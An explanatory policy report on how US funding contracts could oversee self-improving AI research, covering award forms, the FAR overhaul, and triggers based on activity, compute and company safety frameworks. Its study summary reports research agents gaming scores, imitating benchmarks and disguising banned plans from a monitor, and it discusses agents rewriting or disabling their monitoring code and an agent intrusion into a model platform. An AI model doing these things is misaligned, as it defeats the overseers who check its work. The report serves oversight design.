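# Oversight clauses in government contracts that fund self-improving AI systems

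## What self-improving AI is and what a funding contract can control

A self-improving AI system is one whose output (code, data, experiments or designs) is used to build its successors. Governments have started to fund this kind of research, along with a good deal of closely related work. The funding agency signs an award with a performer, the company, university or laboratory that does the research. Oversight clauses are terms of the award that give the agency rights it would otherwise lack, such as the right to test the system, read the records or halt the work. Most precedents for these clauses are American and come from biosafety grants, export-controlled research and classified research.

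Automated AI research is a related term. It covers any AI research in which AI systems carry out steps that human researchers used to do, and the amount of automation varies a lot:

- **Help with single tasks.** A researcher asks a model for a training script, reads it and decides what to do next.
- **Automation of most steps.** People choose the goal and the yardstick. AI agents, which are models that take many actions in a row using tools such as a code editor, then read the literature, propose a method, run the training and interpret the score.
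- **A cycle without people.** The system also chooses what to work on, and its results go into the next version without any person deciding that they should.

Automated AI research and self-improving AI overlap but are not the same. Agents that improve a separate small model are doing automated AI research without improving themselves. A model that writes a tenth of its successor's code counts as self-improving, even if humans do the rest of the project. A funder should care about both properties, because automation determines how much human judgment is left in the work and self-improvement determines whether an error in one version can carry over into the next.

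### What agents could do in August 2026

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, measured how well agents do when they handle most of the steps. They built research agents on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten alignment problems, meaning cases where a model behaves in ways its developers don't want. The problems included deception, sycophancy (caving to a user's stated belief) and compliance with jailbreaks. The agents had to fix each one by training small open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters.

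For each failure, four agents first wrote a survey of the literature. Five research agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round an agent read the survey and a shared leaderboard, searched the web, picked a method and wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any result. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied behavior from a stronger model. The agent then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on a single GPU, and a separate evaluator scored it on three to five public benchmarks. The score for a benchmark $b$ was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

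$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{\text{optimum}_b - \text{baseline}_b}$$

A model that goes from 0.40 to 0.85 on a benchmark with a ceiling of 1 has closed 75% of the gap between its starting score and the ceiling. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction across benchmarks, which falls to zero if the model fails to improve on even one. The evaluator also disqualified methods that significantly hurt the model's mathematics, general knowledge or instruction-following.

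The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their top methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark they had never seen, and the gains held up on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, a summary of the study, reports that the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure.

To compare the agents with humans, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, gave each up to eight hours, and collected 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model usage, against $150 an hour for a person. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while six researchers' proposals closed 20% on average. But this compares the agents' winning methods with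 an average of human ones, and Anthropic puts the agents' lead over the best human proposal at only 20%. The humans also never got to see a score and try again, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. It may matter more to a funder that starting the agents from a human's idea made no measurable difference to how well they did, although people still chose the failures and the benchmarks.

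This is automated AI research but not self-improvement, because Opus 4.8 was training other developers' models. A smaller experiment in the same study came closer to self-improvement. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours trying to fix all ten failures in an early checkpoint of Opus 4.8. The checkpoint was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 and had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 could only write training data, and its best solution used about 2,400 examples. The checkpoint ended at 65% on the alignment audit, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. A contract would have to settle questions such as whether Opus 4.8 is a "successor" of Sonnet 5.

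Chen and colleagues confirmed that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 runs (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. In ten it built training data that imitated the benchmark, and in eight it disguised a banned plan so the reviewer wouldn't recognize it (some runs involved more than one of these). None of the cheating attempts became a reported result. This is only somewhat reassuring, because these agents weren't trying hard to hide, and Anthropic notes that Opus 4.8's misbehavior still tends to show up in its written reasoning, which might not be true of later models.

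### Why a funder would want special terms

When an agency reviews an ordinary research proposal, it can expect the finished device to resemble the description. With a self-improving system, the agency reviews the first version but also pays for later ones, which may behave differently. The Sonnet 5 experiment changed the behavior of a near-frontier model in 60 hours. An agency that checked in quarterly would see the combined effect of about 36 rounds of that length.

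Errors can also build up across versions. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which each agent helps to align the next. They worry that the research will look compelling but contain a critical error that neither humans nor agents spot, leaving people wrongly confident that the next agent is safe. They think this is likely because alignment research includes fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. They set aside sabotage by agents and research failures that everybody knows about. Chen and colleagues deliberately studied only failures that public benchmarks can measure, so their results don't resolve the concern about unnoticed errors.

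People also struggle to keep up with the work these systems produce. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three cases at Arcadia Impact, where each run produced a couple of hundred pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) full of dense jargon. Researchers who looked through the logs often misunderstood what had happened. The Chen study included write-ups partly because its agents produced far more methods than a person could check by rerunning them. A contract could require similar write-ups.

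Public and private money also tend to mix in this kind of work. In the Genesis Mission, a US program for AI in science, a company must cover at least 20% of its own research costs, according to the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2026). If a company did self-improvement research on those terms, public and private money would pay for the same training code. Once the agents had rewritten parts of it, the changes might end up in the company's commercial models, and it would be hard to tell which lines the government had paid for. A clause that covers only "the funded work" would then be difficult to apply.

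### What governments fund now

One of four related US programs clearly funds AI that improves AI. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, announced it in April 2026. DARPA's *Mathematics of Boosting Agentic Communication (MATHBAC)* (2026) describes a 34-month program on how groups of agents make scientific discoveries. The agents stay fixed in Phase I, which lasts 16 months and pays at most $2 million per award. Phase II, planned to begin around the start of 2028, covers what DARPA calls agent self-evolution, which includes "rewriting the agent code based on performance", fine-tuning and creating new agents. The agents would improve at a subject such as chemistry rather than at AI research, but they would still produce their own successors.

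MATHBAC already has some of the mechanisms that oversight would need. DARPA is paying for an independent team to set test problems and check results, and it pays performers when they complete agreed milestones. The Phase I tests measure things like success rate, speed and whether humans can interpret the findings, but not whether an agent has become harder to control after a change. That omission makes sense while the agents are fixed, but it will make less sense later. DARPA plans to update the tests for Phase II, so it still has time to add a test for this.

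The Information Processing Techniques Office's *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)* (2026) is a related call from another part of DARPA. The call is for groups of agents that organize themselves without a central planner and grow from 500 agents to 100,000 over three years. In the last phase, due to start in early 2029, agents will create other agents. This isn't necessarily self-improvement, since a new agent may be no better than the one that made it. Much of the money goes to control, including detectors for agents that drift from their assigned roles.

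DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) describes a joint program with the National Science Foundation for university-led research on interpretability, control and robustness against attack. The program could produce tools for overseeing self-improving systems, but it doesn't pay anyone to build one.

The Genesis Mission has by far the most projects of the four, and it mostly applies AI to other sciences. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) lists 278 selections, with 168 led by universities and only 19 by companies. By October the total had reached 297, and the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) added 12 larger awards worth $159 million, for work such as simulating a fusion device and designing enzymes. One of them uses AI to design microchips, which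 is a step toward building AI, though these chips are for environments such as space and high-radiation sites. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reports that a further $5 billion will come from several federal agencies.

No published award appears to contain a clause written for self-improving AI. Neither the MATHBAC nor the DICE announcement includes one. The Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612*, the templates for Genesis awards, have parts on payment, data use, patents and data rights, but none on self-improvement. An agency may have negotiated such a clause privately, but if so, it hasn't become a model for others.

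### How a clause binds

A contract clause binds only the parties that sign it, unlike a law, which binds everyone it covers. The Department of Energy's national laboratories take part in the Genesis Mission, but they work under their own contracts with the department, and the administrative provisions of the department's Genesis call don't apply to them. The Genesis requirements therefore had to be added to those contracts separately. At Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory, they form Clause H.46 of the *FFDG Prime Contract* (2026), dated July 2026. The clause covers only the laboratory's work under the Genesis call. It also requires the laboratory to put the same requirements into its subcontracts, an arrangement known as a flow-down, without which they would not bind subcontractors.

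An oversight clause is part of the deal an agency makes when it funds research. An applicant can turn down the award, ask for a higher price or argue about the wording. DARPA, for example, asks MATHBAC applicants to mark up its model agreement with the changes they want. The agency has the most bargaining power before it signs, while other applicants still want the money. After that, it usually has to get the performer's agreement or pay to add a substantial new duty.

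A clause in a funding contract can require more than the law does. In DARPA's DICE program, the Information Processing Techniques Office expects that some performers will need DARPA's permission before they publish results, and it requires every performer to sign an agreement to exchange information with all the others. A company doing the same research with its own money would have neither obligation. An agency could likewise require tests of each new version of a self-improving system without waiting for the AI bills now pending in Congress.

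A company can avoid an oversight clause by declining the funding. A company that accepts the funding can still keep its most sensitive work outside the award, unless the contract defines the covered research broadly enough to include that work.

### The example award

A hypothetical award helps show what particular clauses would cost and which problems they would catch. A US agency pays a company $2 million a month for 24 months, or $48 million in all. The company builds agents that design, run and judge training experiments, and it uses the results to develop the next version of the agents. This is a cost-reimbursement award, so the government pays the company's allowable costs as they arise rather than a fixed price for a finished product.

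The example award is large but not outlandish. One month of its funding equals the most a MATHBAC performer can get for all of Phase I. The largest Genesis project that the Department of Energy selected in July, on nuclear energy, totals $60 million over three years, or about $1.7 million a month. If the Genesis cost-sharing rule applied to this award, the company would add at least $12 million of its own.

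Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* describes an earlier experiment in which agents did 800 hours of research for about $18,000, or $22 an hour, including the cost of training models. At that rate, the $2 million would pay for about 90,000 agent-hours a month, equivalent to around 125 agents working day and night. The agents in the Chen study tested roughly 150 methods in at most 240 agent-hours. At that pace, 90,000 agent-hours would produce more than 50,000 experiments a month. The real number would be much lower, because experiments on large models take far longer than half an hour on one GPU, but even a hundredth of that pace would give the agency's reviewers over 500 experiments a month to follow.

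## Choosing the legal form of the award

The agency behind the example award has hundreds of experiments a month to follow, so it will want some rights it can use without asking the company first. How many it gets depends on the legal form of the award. US agencies have four main options: a procurement contract, a grant or cooperative agreement, an other transaction agreement, and a contract to manage a national laboratory. These differ in how much ordinary oversight the agency gets automatically and in how hard it is to add more once work has started.

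### Four forms and what comes with them

The government uses a procurement contract to buy something for its own use. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for these contracts, supplies clauses on inspection, audit, changes and termination. The contracting officer, who has legal authority to sign and change the contract, can include these clauses without negotiating each one.

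A grant supports research that serves a wider public purpose. A cooperative agreement is similar, except that the agency takes a substantial part in the work. An agency may use a contract only when the main purpose is to acquire something for the government's direct benefit or use. This limit appears in both the old and new FAR rules on research, according to a comparison by the law firm Schwabe, *FAR Part 35* (2025).

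Grants come under 2 CFR Part 200, a set of government-wide rules written with universities, nonprofits and states in mind. Each agency therefore decides how far to apply the rules to companies, and a company can't keep a profit unless the award allows one. The rules contain something close to a decision gate, a point where work may continue only after the government accepts stated evidence. An agency can withhold permission to start the next phase until it receives evidence of acceptable performance, but it has to justify this by the recipient's risk or record and lift the condition once the recipient has dealt with the problem.

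An other transaction agreement is a negotiated agreement to which most of the FAR doesn't apply. The Pentagon can sign them under 10 U.S.C. 4021 for research and 4022 for prototypes. Prototypes under section 4022 include proofs of concept, models, processes and agile development, so a lot of AI research would qualify. A prototype agreement must also meet one of four conditions, and the easiest for most AI companies is that a "nontraditional" defense contractor takes a significant part. A nontraditional contractor is roughly a firm that hasn't recently held a defense contract subject to the government's full cost accounting standards.

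Universities, nonprofits and companies run 16 of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories under long-term management contracts, usually in government-owned buildings. The department's own staff run the other one, the National Energy Technology Laboratory. The 16 are federally funded research and development centers, which, as Schwabe sets out, must operate in the public interest, stay free of organizational conflicts of interest and fully disclose their affairs to the sponsoring agency. The department can also add its own directives to a laboratory's contract after giving notice.

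| Form | Oversight by default | What the agency must negotiate | Who can change terms alone | Where disputes go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAR contract (cost-reimbursement research) | Inspection of the work, cost audits, technical reports, termination; a stop-work clause if the contracting officer includes it | Tests of each AI version, decision gates, access to logs and model weights, coverage of privately funded work | The contracting officer, on a short list of matters within the contract's general scope; the company can claim the extra cost | The contracting officer's decision, then a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims |
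| Grant or cooperative agreement | Progress and financial reports, access to records, approval of changes in scope, power to withhold money for noncompliance | AI tests and incident reports, which the agency can make conditions of the award before it signs | The agency, by adding specific conditions and giving its reasons | The agency's own objection process, then a federal court; which court depends on the claim |
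| Other transaction agreement (Pentagon) | For prototypes above $5 million, record access for the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, with exemptions; procurement ethics rules | Nearly everything else, including inspection, audit by the agency, stop-work and termination | Nobody, unless the agreement gives one side that right | The procedure in the agreement, often a meeting of senior officials, and then possibly the Court of Federal Claims |
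| National laboratory management contract | Inspection and audit, government ownership of most records, disclosure to the sponsor, power to stop unsafe work | Duties specific to AI that no department directive covers yet | The department, by adding directives after notice; the contracting officer, by changing the work | The same route as a FAR contract |

The differences matter most when the agency learns something new partway through an award. Suppose six months into the example award, the agents start to rewrite the code that monitors them, and the agency wants an extra test of every new version. The test costs $150,000 a month, or $2.7 million over the remaining 18 months.

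Under a FAR contract, the contracting officer could order the test as a change to the specifications and raise the estimated cost by $2.7 million, about 6% of the award. The company would have to run the test even while it disputed the price. It might also argue that the test isn't a change to the specifications, because the usual changes clause for this kind of research covers only specifications, shipping, and the place of inspection or delivery. Under a grant, the agency could impose the test as a specific condition if it could show a risk, and the company could ask the agency to reconsider. The Department of Energy could put the requirement in a directive for its laboratories, though a new directive can take a long time to write. Under an other transaction agreement, the agency would have to ask for the test, and the company could refuse or want something in return. Under any of these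 forms, pricing the extra test at the start, as an option the agency can exercise alone, would be simpler.

European funders divide these powers differently. Under the model grant agreement for Horizon Europe, the European Union's main research program, the European Commission can check the work, have outside experts review it and audit the accounts, both during the project and for a set time after the final payment. After hearing the recipient's side, it can suspend payments or the whole grant over a serious breach. It doesn't reimburse costs from the period of suspension. It can also end a project that it finds ethically unacceptable. But both sides must agree to amend the agreement, and disputes generally go to the EU's General Court. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) works more like an agency using other transactions. Its program directors agree milestones with each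 team and can stop funding work that falls short, under a funding agreement backed by little detailed regulation. Parliament exempted ARIA from the freedom of information law, so the public is less able to see whether it uses these powers.

### Why AI companies prefer other transactions

For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed decision-makers at AI firms and interviewed some of them about working with the Pentagon. The firms found the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its contracting rules. They wanted quick awards and negotiated agreements that leave room to change direction, and they disliked fixed requirements and regulations with no equivalent in the commercial market. Bowne recommends that Congress widen the Pentagon's authority to use other transactions. The firms' preferences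 are believable, but an agency can't learn from a study of what attracts companies how much oversight it loses by accommodating those preferences.

The government also favors this form. A 2017 law, reproduced in the notes to the U.S. Code, directed the Secretary of Defense to establish a preference for other transactions in science, technology and prototyping programs. The Department of Energy has separate authority to use them, and its templates for the Genesis Mission are other transaction agreements.

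The best-known AI examples date from the summer of 2025. On July 14, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO (2025)) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The companies were to develop "agentic AI workflows" for a range of military missions. This is applied work rather than self-improvement, so the awards matter here for their legal form. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University, identifies all four as other transactions in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*

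OpenAI's June 2025 agreement has a $200 million ceiling, but the Pentagon committed only $1.9 million at signing, about 1% of the ceiling, according to GovCon Wire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work*. HigherGov, a database of federal awards, lists a potential value of just under $2 million and an end date that has been extended by a year to June 2027. A company of OpenAI's size would lose little by walking away from that sum, so the Pentagon's leverage comes mainly from the prospect of later work.

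The Pentagon's description of the OpenAI award, which HigherGov reprints, also calls it a "fixed amount" agreement. Under such an agreement, the government pays set sums and has less reason to look at what the work cost. That would be a loss in self-improvement research, because computing bills are a useful record of what a company trained and when. A company that bills the agency for its actual costs has to keep that record to support its bills.

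An agency that chooses an other transaction gives up several more things:

- It loses the safety net for drafting mistakes. In *G.L. Christian & Associates v. United States* (1963), the Court of Claims held that a mandatory clause can bind the parties to a procurement contract even if the contract leaves it out. If an agency forgets the stop-work clause in an other transaction, it probably has no stop-work right.
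- The company doesn't automatically have to keep working during a dispute. The parties have to write that duty in.
- There is less precedent. Judges and boards have interpreted the standard FAR clauses for decades, whereas a clause that two parties wrote last month may have no case law behind it.
- The public may see less. The research statute, as it stood in Justia's *2014 US Code* (2014), let the Pentagon withhold certain information from freedom of information requests for five years. Section 4021 carries on that protection, which covers proposals and confidential technical information from companies.

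The form can still support oversight. Tillipman points out in Washington Technology that the parties can agree on whatever they like, so an agency can obtain broad rights and a company can obtain restrictions on the government. An agency with good lawyers and technical staff could get better access to training logs this way than any standard FAR clause would give it. But it has to think of everything in advance and then win each point in negotiation with a company that probably knows the technology better.

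Other transactions also compare well with the way agencies usually buy AI. According to Tillipman, agencies most often buy it as a commercial product, under FAR rules that limit how far they can go beyond terms customary in the marketplace. Negotiated contracts give agencies the most room within the FAR to write their own terms, but agencies tend to avoid them for AI because they are slow. The comparison matters less for self-improvement research, since companies don't sell unfinished research as a standard product.

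### What the FAR overhaul takes away

FAR contracts are also losing default terms. Executive Order 14275, issued in April 2025, started a rewrite of the whole regulation. DoD's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 35* says that, under the order, the FAR should contain only provisions "required by statute or essential to sound procurement". DoD has used the new research rules since February 1, 2026.

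Several of the deleted provisions that Schwabe shows would have helped an agency oversee this kind of work. The old rules called for a clear statement of the work, and for agencies to consider what reports and other items the contractor should hand over at set intervals. They also required every research contract to specify the technical data that the contractor must deliver, because the standard data clauses don't require delivery of any. The research part no longer includes that requirement, but the standard clauses still don't require delivery, so an agency that doesn't list test logs as a deliverable may have no right to receive them.

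The old rules on universities and nonprofits came closest to a control on self-improvement. When the work was loosely defined, the contract had to name a lead researcher who would be "closely involved and continuously responsible". The contractor needed approval to replace that person or to change the subject, objectives or methodology. For more precisely defined research, a contracting officer could add the same terms if the government needed to oversee the methods. The rewrite drops all of this. The old wording wouldn't work very well in the example award, since the agents might change their method hundreds of times a month. But an agency could still require a responsible human, and require approval only for important changes, such as changes to the goal the agents optimize or the system that monitors them.

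The overhaul keeps some useful requirements. Contractors must still provide technical reports as a permanent record of the work. Applicants must still identify the technical uncertainties in their proposals and disclose any scientific work they plan to subcontract, but the overhaul drops the broader instruction that contractors shouldn't subcontract such work without the contracting officer's advance knowledge. It also adds duties in other areas. Ward & Berry's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul (RFO) Continues to Progress* describes a proposed standard 72-hour deadline for various security reports.

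Most of the deletions leave the matter to the agency's discretion. A contracting officer can still require a detailed work statement or approve changes of method, but will have to remember to do so and may have to justify the term to a company that finds it unusual. Sheppard Mullin's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Tracker Analysis* gives the example of market research procedures that no law requires, which are moving from the rules into guides for contracting staff. Shorter mandatory rules also leave courts fewer clauses to read into a contract under the *Christian* decision.

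The overhaul is unfinished, and agencies have been working from interim texts since 2025. OMB (2026), the White House budget office, announced the first of three releases of formal proposals in June 2026. The second came on September 18 and included the research rules. The law firm Wiley, in *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), counts eight of twelve rulemakings under way, with comments on the September proposals due by October 19 and no date for final rules. Wiley expected the last four proposals before the end of the year, according to its tracker, *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026). Those appear to include the parts on contract administration and auditing, contract modifications and quality assurance, which matter more for oversight than most of what the council has already proposed. The rewrite also adds a sunset process for regulations, according to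 Hogan Lovells' *FAR Council Releases Multiple RFO Proposed Rules*, so even the final text may not last.

The safest approach for an agency writing a contract now is to print the important clauses in full instead of citing them by number. FAR changes normally apply to new solicitations, so the example award would probably keep its original terms for all 24 months unless both sides agreed to update them.

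### A form for the example award

The example award should be a negotiated, cost-reimbursement contract under the FAR. Standard clauses would give the agency rights to inspect the work, audit costs, order some changes and end the contract, so it could use its bargaining power to get terms that no standard clause provides, such as tests of each new version. The company would also have to keep working during most disputes. Monthly cost claims would give the agency a running record of how much computing the agents used.

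The other forms fit less well. A grant would be right if the agency only wanted to support the field, but here it wants results it can use, and the company will expect a profit. A national laboratory would be easier to control, but an agency can't set up a new one, or change an existing one's basic mission, without first checking that existing sources can't do the job. The company's researchers and models would also still be outside the laboratory. A laboratory might be more useful as an independent tester of the company's agents.

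The main argument against a FAR contract is that a strong AI company may refuse it, because negotiation takes time and a company without a suitable accounting system would have to build one. A broad agency announcement, which is an open call for research ideas, would reduce the delay because reviewers can judge each proposal on its merits without ranking it against the others. It can fund research and some development, but not the development of a specific system, so the agency would have to define the work as advancing the science of automated research rather than building one product.

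Cost-reimbursement has also become harder to justify. Executive Order 14402 (*Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting*, Federal Register, 2026) makes fixed-price contracts the default. A contracting officer who wants another type must explain why in writing to the head of the agency. The agency head or a delegate must also approve the contract if its value exceeds $100 million at the Pentagon, $35 million at NASA, $25 million at the Department of Homeland Security or $10 million elsewhere. At $48 million, the example award would exceed every threshold except the Pentagon's.

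Contracts that involve "research and development or pre-production development for major systems acquisition" are exempt from this approval. It isn't clear whether the last four words also limit "research and development". The broader reading, which exempts all research, seems more likely because the order also cites the FAR part that covers research in general. A cautious civilian agency would get the approval anyway. At the Pentagon, a fixed price might take more paperwork. Before DoD awards a fixed-price development contract above $25 million, an under secretary must find in writing that the risks are low enough to set a realistic price. That finding would be hard to make for agents that will redesign themselves several times before the contract ends.

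If the company still refuses a FAR contract, the agency could use an other transaction instead, provided it has the authority. At the Pentagon, $48 million is below the $100 million level at which a prototype agreement needs a special written finding. If the company qualified only by paying a third of the total cost, it would have to put in $24 million, twice its share under the Genesis rule. The agency should then copy into the agreement the FAR clauses it can't do without, including inspection, audit, changes, stop-work, termination and the duty to keep working during a dispute.

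The agreement could also use the prospect of a production contract, which is probably what the company wants most. Under the U.S. Code, participants that won a competition for a prototype project can receive a production contract without competing again if the department determines that they completed the project successfully. The agreement could define success to include passing the final safety tests and handing over the records, which would give the company a commercial reason to comply even if the $48 million alone didn't.

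## Defining which research and which organisations the clauses cover

The agency's rights to inspect, audit and halt work under a FAR contract cover only the work the contract describes. Suppose the contract for the example award covers "development of research agents". If the agents rewrite their own training code and the company classifies that work as infrastructure maintenance, the company can argue that it owes the agency no test, no logs and no incident report. The agency might eventually win that argument, but the agents would probably have gone through several more versions by then.

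A definition can also be too broad. If the clauses cover every use of AI on the project, the reviewers who already have 500 or more experiments a month to follow will also receive reports about corrected typos. The agency will pay for this paperwork, since this is a cost-reimbursement award.

A lot therefore depends on the trigger, the fact that brings a piece of work under the clauses. Ideally, the trigger would occur before the risky step, be visible in the company's ordinary records, and still apply if the work were relabeled.

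### Activity, capability, automation and spending

An activity trigger covers any work in which an AI system changes the code, data or tests used to build an AI system. This is close to the definition of self-improvement, and it's fairly easy to check because version control software records each change and the account that made it. But the wording covers a lot of harmless work, such as a coding assistant renaming a variable in a training script. It can also miss indirect influence. If an agent recommends a new training method in a memo and an engineer implements it, the records show the change as the engineer's. The contract should therefore cover changes that an AI system designs as well as those it makes.

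A capability trigger starts the duties when a system passes some test. Similarly, one US coronavirus grant required the grantee to stop work and report if an altered virus grew too fast. This kind of trigger targets what the agency is worried about, but the company has to train a version before testing it, and scores vary from run to run. Some agents in the Chen study resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. A company near a threshold could rerun a test until it got a low score. A capability trigger would also miss a mediocre agent that disables the software monitoring it.

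Some measures of capability would hardly change as a system improved itself. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that AI developers set themselves limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text before any further training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomes shared measures but notes that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. If the company in the example award built every version of its agents on one base model, the pretraining loss would stay the same for 24 months, however much the agents improved.

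Another option is to measure the share of research steps that AI systems carry out. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes this as a public indicator, along with measures of how well people oversee agents and how a company allocates its computing. The share would make a poor contract term on its own, because someone has to decide what counts as a step. If a company divides its process into ten steps and agents do eight of them, a clause that takes effect at 80% applies. If the company then splits one of the human steps into three, the share falls to 67% and the clause no longer applies, even though the work hasn't changed. Steps also differ in importance. An agent that only scores new versions automates a tenth of the process, but its mistakes determine which version the company keeps.

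Dollar thresholds are common in government contracts because accountants can check them, but they suit this research badly because self-improvement can be very cheap. Five agents working for 48 hours in the Chen study used less than $1,000 of model time. A trigger of $100,000 per experiment would have covered a routine order for chips but none of the agents' work.

### Why computing power is a weak trigger

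Some AI laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to define what they cover. A company knows this number roughly in advance, and it is harder to dispute than a model's capability. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A post on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), quotes the further remark that "in many cases they used considerably less" and notes that the figures include reinforcement learning. A reply to the post points out that the largest models may have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" of them. A 10²⁶ threshold might therefore still cover the largest models, but an agency is unlikely to want to exempt everything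 below it.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a similar conclusion for regulation. He said that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs could miss capable models, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Under that threshold, the rules had also not covered the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic has proposed 10²⁵ since June. It believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so the lower threshold would probably bring more of its models than of theirs under the rules.

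Even 10²⁵ would do little for the example award. Assume that a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. If the company spent the entire $48 million on a single training run, it would get 24 million chip-hours. The number of operations would be:

$$24{,}000{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 4 \times 10^{14} \approx 3.5 \times 10^{25}$$

That is about a third of 10²⁶. A run of 10²⁵ operations would cost roughly $14 million, or seven months of funding. On the same assumptions, one experiment in the Chen study (half an hour on one GPU) would use about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations, around 14 million times less. Even 50,000 such experiments would come to less than 1% of the lower threshold, so the company could change its agents radically without reaching it.

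Computing records are more useful as a check on what the company reports. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log every workload, with details such as the GPU-hours, the model and the person who ran it. They argue that a basic version wouldn't withstand a company determined to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. For a company that spends $1 billion a year on computing, 6% is $60 million, which is more than the whole example award. Company-wide logs therefore couldn't rule out covered research elsewhere. Logs from the machines the award pays for could still show that a job filed under maintenance was really a training run.

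### Thresholds in the companies' own frameworks

An agency could save some drafting by borrowing from AI developers' safety frameworks, which set out when a model needs stronger protections. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework all have thresholds for AI that does AI research.

| Framework | What meets the threshold | Main problem in a contract |
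|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five; or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | The doubling is relative to a world without much AI help, which nobody can observe |
| Google, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Use of a model has substantially sped up AI progress; or a model can do all the work of any one Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | "Substantially" has no number attached |
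| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | "High": as much help as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant; "Critical": a superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | An outsider can't easily reconstruct how productive the company was in 2024 |

Anthropic's wording is the most exact of the three, and it shows how hard it is to apply a measure of progress. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, a company normally increases its computing threefold and its efficiency threefold each year, for a combined factor of 9. The threshold would require a factor of 81 in one year, because the gains from two normal years multiply. It also isn't enough for researchers to become twice as productive, since doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double the results.

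*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how Anthropic applied this test. On November 9, 2026, the company said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The next day, it said in a securities filing that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had calculated from Anthropic's private August figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, which in the example above would mean 76-fold growth instead of 81-fold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that the company hadn't yet met the threshold in July.

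Those statements can all be true, because a company-wide trend is different from a single model. But in a contract dispute, the company would hold nearly all the evidence about whether the clause covered it. Zinner also notes that Anthropic admitted it didn't notice an earlier acceleration until after it had happened. If a trigger depends on the company noticing an acceleration, some of the research will be over before the duties start.

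Google's team-based wording would be the easiest to adapt. *Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026) quotes it: the model "can fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google". An agency could replace "at Google" with "working under this award". A team is a definite group of people, and under a cost-reimbursement contract the agency already sees what the team and the agents each cost. However, the trigger would come late, since agents that did 90% of a team's work wouldn't meet it. It would work better for adding extra duties than for deciding whether any duties apply.

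Borrowing Google's definition of "the same model" would be a mistake. According to Rijo, versions count as the same model under the framework if their basic capabilities come from the same foundational training run. The agents in the example award could go through 20 versions on one base model, and an agency with a right to test "each new model" could then test them only once. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of the framework, finds that it relies on internal judgment with limited outside accountability. A contract that borrows the framework's wording should therefore let the agency, or a tester it chooses, decide whether the agents have met the threshold.

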